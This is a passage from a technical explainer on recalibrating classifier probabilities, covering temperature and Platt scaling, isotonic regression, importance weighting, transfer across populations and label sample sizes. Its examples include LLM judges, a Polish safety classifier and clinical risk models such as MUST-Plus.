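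Binning into equal groups reduced ECE on the classical tabular models more than any other method, but it had the worst Brier score. ECE is itself calculated using bins, which gives an advantage to scores that are already binned, and it does not penalise the loss of ordering that binning causes. A method that guarantees calibration can therefore lose more in detail than it gains in accuracy. Smoothing usually helped. Centred isotonic regression did better than ordinary isotonic regression on both tabular collections, though not on the image models.

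Temperature scaling's single parameter is an advantage when there are many classes. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, temperature scaling did better than fitting a separate Platt map for each class. Fitting a separate isotonic or binned map for each class did worse than no recalibration.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on tabular yes-or-no problems. They report the average change in log loss and how often each calibration method improved it.

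| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of tests improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% |

Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but raised log loss slightly on average, which is consistent with its tendency to give a few cases a probability of 0 or 1. Platt scaling did worse here than in Berta and colleagues' comparison, possibly because one used logits as its input and the other used probabilities.

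Smaller studies don't all agree on which method is best. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five models in the telephone-customer study. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or binning changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. Berta and colleagues did not test language models, so their ranking may not apply to them. But for yes-or-no scores, there is little reason to prefer temperature scaling over Platt scaling, which includes it as a special case and has only one more parameter.

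### Choosing by ranking and recalibrating afterwards

If recalibration can repair the probabilities but not the ranking, it seems sensible to choose the model that ranks best and correct its probabilities later. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* argues for this: "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." Recalibration may require only a few hours' work to fit two parameters, while improving the ranking requires more informative features, more data or a better model.

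Choosing between models by a proper score before recalibrating them can discard the better one. The chatbot classifier's inflated probabilities give it a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.50, so a developer who compared only these scores would choose the constant forecast, even though the classifier is clearly better after recalibration.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) applies the idea within a single training run. Developers usually stop training when the loss on validation cases is lowest. But calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different times, so this stopping point is a compromise between them. The paper proposes stopping when refinement error is lowest, then recalibrating with a method such as temperature scaling.

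The argument holds only under several conditions, including that the model is miscalibrated to begin with. In the results behind *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Venn–Abers lowered log loss in 85% of tests for XGBoost, a badly calibrated tree method, but in only 24% for CatBoost, a well-calibrated one. Recalibration also takes labelled cases away from training. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that their recalibrated models trained on less data, so some of the harm may come from the smaller training set rather than the map. A developer can check whether recalibration helps by comparing log loss or Brier score before and after, on cases not used to fit the model or the map.

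The labelled sample must also contain enough positives. At a 1% base rate, 1,000 labelled requests contain about 10. Even if the developer knows that the slope is 1, the intercept has a standard error of about 0.32, so the 95% interval for the odds runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. For the chatbot's high band, where the true probability is 5.7%, the estimated probability could plausibly fall anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Collecting enough labels to narrow that range may be expensive.

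The measure of ranking must also suit the decision. This matters when comparing the three-band classifier with one that has only two bands, a low band with 2% of positives and 50% of negatives, and a high band with everything else. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated and face 10,000 requests, half of them positive. A miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block.

| Classifier | AUROC | Brier score | Wrongly blocked | Missed positives | Total cost |
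|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands | 0.825 | 0.161 | 2,000 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Two bands | 0.74 | 0.175 | 2,500 | 100 | 2,900 |

The two-band classifier has the worse AUROC and Brier score, but it is better at finding requests that are safe to let through, which matters most at a 20% threshold. If the threshold is known, the developer should recalibrate each candidate and then compare their expected losses or net benefit at that threshold.

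Finally, recalibration requires labelled cases, which a clinic using a published risk score often doesn't have. If such a clinic chose by AUROC alone, it would pick NICE Framingham over QRISK2-2011 and be unable to correct NICE Framingham's overestimated risks.

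## Why a recalibration fitted on one population can fail on another

A clinic with no labelled cases might use a recalibration map fitted at a hospital. The map only records how often hospital cases with each score were positive. If the same score carries a different risk at the clinic, the recalibrated probabilities will be wrong.

Recalibrated risks can be even less accurate in another population than the original ones. eFalls, which predicts falls, overestimated their number in Bradford but underestimated it among the working-age patients of a mental health trust. Multiplying every risk by 0.43 would correct the total in Bradford. The trust had 1.6 times as many falls as predicted, and the same correction would raise that ratio to 3.7.

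Part of a recalibration may still transfer to another population. Chen and colleagues report calibration slopes of 1.25 in Bradford and 1.22 at the trust, so the predicted risks were too close together by nearly the same amount in both places. The trust could have used Bradford's correction for the spread of the risks, but not its correction for their level.

Sometimes the spread of predicted risks doesn't transfer either. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a breast cancer model tested in eight countries. The calibration slope expected in a new country ranged from 0.41 to 1.58, so the predicted risks might need to move much closer together or much further apart.

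### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee calibration in a new population using only unlabelled cases, unless it assumes something about how the outcome depends on the features and the score. Expectation-maximization, for example, can use unlabelled cases to adapt a recalibration map to a changed base rate, but it assumes label shift.

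Suppose all the new cases have identical features, and that either 25% or 75% of them are positive. The unlabelled data are the same either way, so any method must return the same probability q. Its error is |q − 0.25| if 25% are positive and |q − 0.75| if 75% are. Since 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5 apart, at least one of these errors must be 0.25 or more. If the two possible rates are 0% and 100% instead, the same argument shows that at least one error must be 0.5 or more.

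Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help, because they look the same in both scenarios. The chatbot's disguised requests caused a milder version of this problem, since each band held the same share of requests whether the base rate was 1% with disguised positives or 0.6% with undisguised ones.

Knowing the new base rate isn't enough either. When forbidden requests became harder to recognize, the true probabilities of the low and high bands changed even though half of all requests were still positive. Afrin and Shihab give a more extreme example in which the base rate stays the same and the borrowed recalibration map is wrong by 0.5 for every case.

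*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate a model without labels, using a second model that is assumed to be approximately calibrated. That assumption is why the method doesn't contradict the proof. When nobody knows which of two models is better calibrated, the paper suggests using a small labelled sample to find out.

### When importance weighting works

Importance weighting is a way to use old labelled cases when the mix of cases has changed. Each old case gets the weight

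w(x) = share of new cases with features x / share of old cases with features x.

The weighted average loss on the old cases then equals the average loss on the new ones, so a developer can use the old labels to fit a recalibration map for the new population.

In the earlier example, the chatbot's high band changed from 2,500 English requests and 1,000 in other languages to 1,000 in English and 2,500 in other languages. Each old English request gets a weight of 0.4, and each old request in another language gets 2.5. The weighted number of positives is 2,400 × 0.4 + 600 × 2.5 = 2,460 out of 3,500, or about 70%, which is the correct probability for the new mix.

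Weighting works only if cases with the same features have the same chance of being positive in both populations. If only 30% of the new requests in other languages were positive, the correct answer would be 49%, but the weighted average would still be 70%, and no check of the unlabelled data could detect the error.

The old data must also include every kind of case found in the new population. If the operator opens the chatbot to Polish speakers and has no labelled Polish requests, reweighting the old requests can't replace the missing ones. When the two populations overlap only partly, a few old cases may get most of the weight, which makes the weighted data less informative. In the example above, the 3,500 weighted requests are about as informative as 1,840 unweighted ones.

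Real cases have too many features for anyone to count how common each combination is, so developers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. Each case's weight is proportional to the classifier's odds that the case is new. If the classifier separates the two populations perfectly, they have no usable overlap in the features it uses.

### Language-model judges in eight domains

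Afrin and Shihab also tested how well borrowed maps work for language-model judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Each judge rated the correctness of answers from 0 to 1. The study used 13 judges and 40 answers from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, programming, summarization and reading comprehension. In each of 1,176 transfers, it applied a map fitted for one judge in one domain to another domain.

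The main experiment had eight judges, all open models with at most about seven billion parameters, and 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. The researchers fitted each map on 24 answers from the first domain and tested it on 24 from the second. They used the other 16 answers from the second domain as local labels for comparison. The table gives the average change in Brier score relative to the judges' raw scores, so a negative number is an improvement.

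| Method | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling, then label-shift correction | One other domain, plus 16 unlabelled local scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
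| Temperature scaling | 16 local labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 local labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Local temperature scaling did best, but temperature scaling fitted elsewhere was close behind, and their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely. The raw scores help explain the small gap, since their average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.50. A high temperature moves every score towards 0.50 and never past it, so it is a fairly safe correction for judges that are overconfident in most domains. Even after local temperature scaling, the average Brier score was 0.243, barely better than always answering 0.50.

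Platt scaling and isotonic regression also learn how often answers were correct in the first domain, which may be very different in the second. In 20% of the Platt maps fitted on one domain and applied to another, the slope was practically zero. Such a map gives every answer in the second domain about the same probability, which is the share of correct answers in the first.

The label-shift correction was the only method that worsened the Brier score on average. It did help in an artificial test where only the base rate changed, so it probably failed because a move from, say, mathematics to summarization changes much more than the base rate.

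The average Brier score was 0.362 with or without importance weighting. A classifier given only the questions' words usually separated the two domains perfectly, so the old answers all got nearly equal weights. In an artificial test where the domains did overlap, weighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. The method therefore worked, but the original domains had no usable overlap in their wording.

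The case for using local labels is stronger with better judges. Four newer open models had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened their scores in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 local labels improved the average by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge, showed the same pattern. Some of this gain may come simply from estimating the share of correct answers in the new domain.

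In Afrin and Shihab's study, the difference in the share of correct answers between two domains was a weak predictor of bad transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the difference also requires local labels, which would be more useful for fitting a local map.

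The study is weak evidence about any particular transfer, because a test on 24 answers is very noisy. The judges' average AUROC was only 0.61, so the study is also not a clear example of good ranking with bad probabilities. Their AUROC changed by 0.117 on average from one domain to another, although chance could account for much of that in samples this small.

### A Polish safety classifier that kept its ranking

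*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports a clearer example. Its classifier gives a Polish text a separate probability for each of five kinds of harmful content. The researchers tested it on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts written in a different style from most of the classifier's training data. The table shows results for an early version, Baszta 0.2.

| Category | AUROC on Gadzi Język | Mean probability for positives, validation data | Mean probability for positives, Gadzi Język |
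|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Self-harm | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Crime | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

For sexual content and self-harm, the classifier still ranked the prompts well, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it would miss most of the positives. The AUROCs for these two categories are imprecise because they are based on 18 and 31 positives. For crime, even the ranking was weak.

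A lower average score for positives can be correct when positives are rarer. The chatbot's calibrated probabilities average 0.68 for positives at a 50% base rate and 0.04 at a 1% base rate. Sexual content made up about 17% of the training texts (counted for a later version of the classifier) and 3.5% of Gadzi Język, so some of the drop in its average score was probably appropriate. Self-harm was about equally common in both, so a change in the base rate can't explain its drop.

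Górski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling transfers to the new prompts but Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't. Their experiments can't support that conclusion, because they gave the methods different data and applied them to different versions of the classifier. The results below are macro F1 scores, the average of the five categories' F1 scores.

| Method | Version | Fitted on | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
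|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.2 | Validation data | 0.178 | 0.218 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2 | Validation data | 0.178 | 0.216 |
| New thresholds only | 1.0 | 172 Gadzi Język prompts | 0.493 | 0.603 |
| Temperature scaling and new thresholds | 1.0 | 172 Gadzi Język prompts | 0.493 | 0.699 |

Temperature scaling used 172 labelled prompts from the target set, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression used none. It also used new thresholds, whereas the other two methods seem to have kept the cut-off of 0.5.

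The improvement from 0.603 to 0.699 can't come from better probabilities either. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so any threshold on the scaled scores selects the same texts as some threshold on the raw scores. For crime, the fitted temperature was 4.3 and the threshold was 0.025, which is equivalent to a threshold of about one in seven million on the raw scores. The published thresholds are all multiples of 0.025, so the search without temperature scaling probably didn't include a value that low. A finer search could have found the same cut-off on the raw scores.

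F1 at a tuned threshold doesn't measure calibration, but the Brier score and ECE do. Temperature scaling improved the average Brier score on Gadzi Język from 0.075 to 0.068 but worsened the ECE from 0.092 to 0.107.

The fitted settings were also unusable. Gadzi Język contains no safe texts, and 505 of its 520 prompts count as crime, so false alarms had almost no effect on the fit. A typical safe text originally had a crime probability of about 4%. Dividing its logit by 4.3 raised this to about 30%, far above the 2.5% threshold, and the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

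Górski and colleagues found this fault themselves and refitted the temperatures and thresholds on 2,297 validation texts that included safe ones. The classifier then flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its macro F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496. The recalibration sample therefore has to include the ordinary negatives that make up most of the new traffic, as well as the difficult cases.

### How many local labels are enough?

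The 16 labels that helped the judges would be almost useless to the chatbot's operator. At a 1% base rate, 16 randomly chosen requests have an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of containing no positives, and no method can learn from such a sample how risk rises with the score. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, counts recalibration as failed when the local sample contains only one class. In one setting it covers, with 100 random cases and a 3% base rate, this would happen about one time in 20.

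A small sample can still correct a large calibration error. In *MedJev* (2026), a test of a medical model that needs no task-specific training, Platt scaling on 50 local labels reduced the ECE for predicting death in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03. With 200 labels, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no tasks about individual patients, and AUROC stayed the same.

Retraining the whole model takes many more labels than recalibrating it. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* describes a score that researchers refitted on 250 new respondents at a time, of whom typically 19 to 27 had attempted suicide. Compared with leaving the old score unchanged, refitting every weight lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 and slightly worsened the Brier score.

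Most published guidance on sample size is about testing a model, not recalibrating it. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 positives and ideally 200 or more. For the chatbot, that means 10,000 to 20,000 randomly chosen requests. If the operator fitted only a constant to 10,000 labels, the estimated odds would usually be within about 20% of the true ones.

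In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat such rules as a starting point and calculate the sample size for each model separately. For a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, they wanted 95% intervals no wider than 0.1 for AUROC and 0.3 for the calibration slope. AUROC required 347 patients and the slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. They also simulated testing a perfectly calibrated model on samples of 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves showed observed risks anywhere from 0 to about 30%.

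To check a recalibration map, an operator needs labelled cases that were not used to fit it. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the errors an update was fitted to remove cannot be detected in the cases used to fit it. Chen and colleagues, for example, recalibrated and evaluated eFalls on the same patients from the trust. The slope of 1.000 follows from the fitting method, so it is not evidence that the map will work on later patients.

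### Choosing which cases to label

Random sampling wastes labels when most cases have a very low risk. The operator can instead label more of the high-scoring requests and use weights to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the base rate is 1% and the operator labels 1,000 requests, 800 of them from the high band.

| Band | Share of traffic | Labels | Expected positives | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
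| Low | 59.5% | 100 | 0.2 | 5.95 |
| Medium | 30% | 100 | 1 | 3.00 |
| High | 10.5% | 800 | 46 | 0.13 |

The sample should contain about 47 positives, compared with 10 in a random sample of the same size. The standard error of the high band's probability falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.8. Each label's weight is its band's share of the traffic divided by the band's share of the labels. The weights lower the expected estimate of the base rate from 4.7% to the correct 1%.

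This is importance weighting again, but here the operator knows that both conditions hold. The operator draws labels at random within each band, so positives are as common among the labelled requests in a band as among all requests in it, and every band gets some labels. If the operator skipped the low band, the sample would not show whether disguised requests were passing through it. Even 100 labels there are a weak check, since weighting would make a single positive count as almost six positives.

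Many organizations unintentionally choose which cases to label by score, because staff check only the cases the model flags. Those labels can give the right probabilities at high scores, but they may mislead if staff also choose cases for reasons the score doesn't include, such as a complaint from another user.

### A malnutrition model recalibrated after deployment

In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) recalibrated MUST-Plus, a random forest. Five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system have used it since 2020 to decide which patients a dietitian should see first. In 2021 and 2022, the model ranked patients well, with a c-index (equivalent to AUROC here) of 0.81, but greatly overestimated their risk of malnutrition.

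The researchers fitted new maps on about 49,600 patients from those two years and tested them on 17,278 patients from January to September 2023. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.19 to 0.04 when they adjusted only the intercept, and to 0.01 when they adjusted the slope as well.

The original errors differed between groups, especially between women and men.

| Group | Intercept before | Average gap before | Average gap after |
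|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −1.49 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Men | −0.88 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Black patients | −1.07 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| White patients | −1.17 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Recalibration improved the results for both women and men, probably because Liou and colleagues fitted a separate map for each group. The groups' slopes were almost equal, so a single map would have left their intercepts about 0.6 apart, but after recalibration the difference was only 0.11. A hospital that used one map for all its patients should not expect such even results.

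Recalibration also changed who got flagged. Overall, sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and specificity rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Among women, sensitivity fell to 0.27. This probably happened because the cut-offs stayed the same. The hospitals had chosen cut-offs between 0.44 and 0.58 for the old, inflated scores. According to the reported intercept and slope, an old score of 0.50 corresponds to a true risk of about 24%, so lowering a cut-off of 0.50 to 0.24 would have flagged the same patients as before. Liou and colleagues also expect lower cut-offs to restore sensitivity.

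The results apply only to patients whom a dietitian assessed. MUST-Plus partly determined which patients those were, so the recalibrated probabilities may not be accurate for the hospitals' other patients.

### How often a map needs refitting

No study described here supports a fixed schedule for recalibration. MUST-Plus was miscalibrated within about two years of deployment, but Liou and colleagues don't report its initial calibration, so the error may have been present from the start. Their new map still worked reasonably well over the following nine months, though its slope of 0.88 means that the predicted risks had become slightly too extreme. In the Veterans Affairs hospitals, how much calibration worsened over the years depended on the type of model.

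The suicide-attempt score was fitted on one national survey and tested on the next, two years later. Across three such tests, its AUROC stayed between 0.854 and 0.865, while its calibration intercept went from 0.04 to 0.13 and then to −0.16. Replacing older data with the most recent survey did not reliably improve the score. If errors change direction like this, a recalibration that corrects the error in one survey can increase the error in the next.

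An operator can instead label a small random sample at regular intervals and refit the map when the number of positives differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain. The chatbot's operator would expect about 10 positives in 1,000 labels, and would rarely see fewer than 4 or more than 17 by chance. If the base rate doubled to 2%, a single sample would contain more than 17 positives about 70% of the time. If it rose to 1.5%, this would happen only about 25% of the time, so the operator would need to combine several samples to detect the change.
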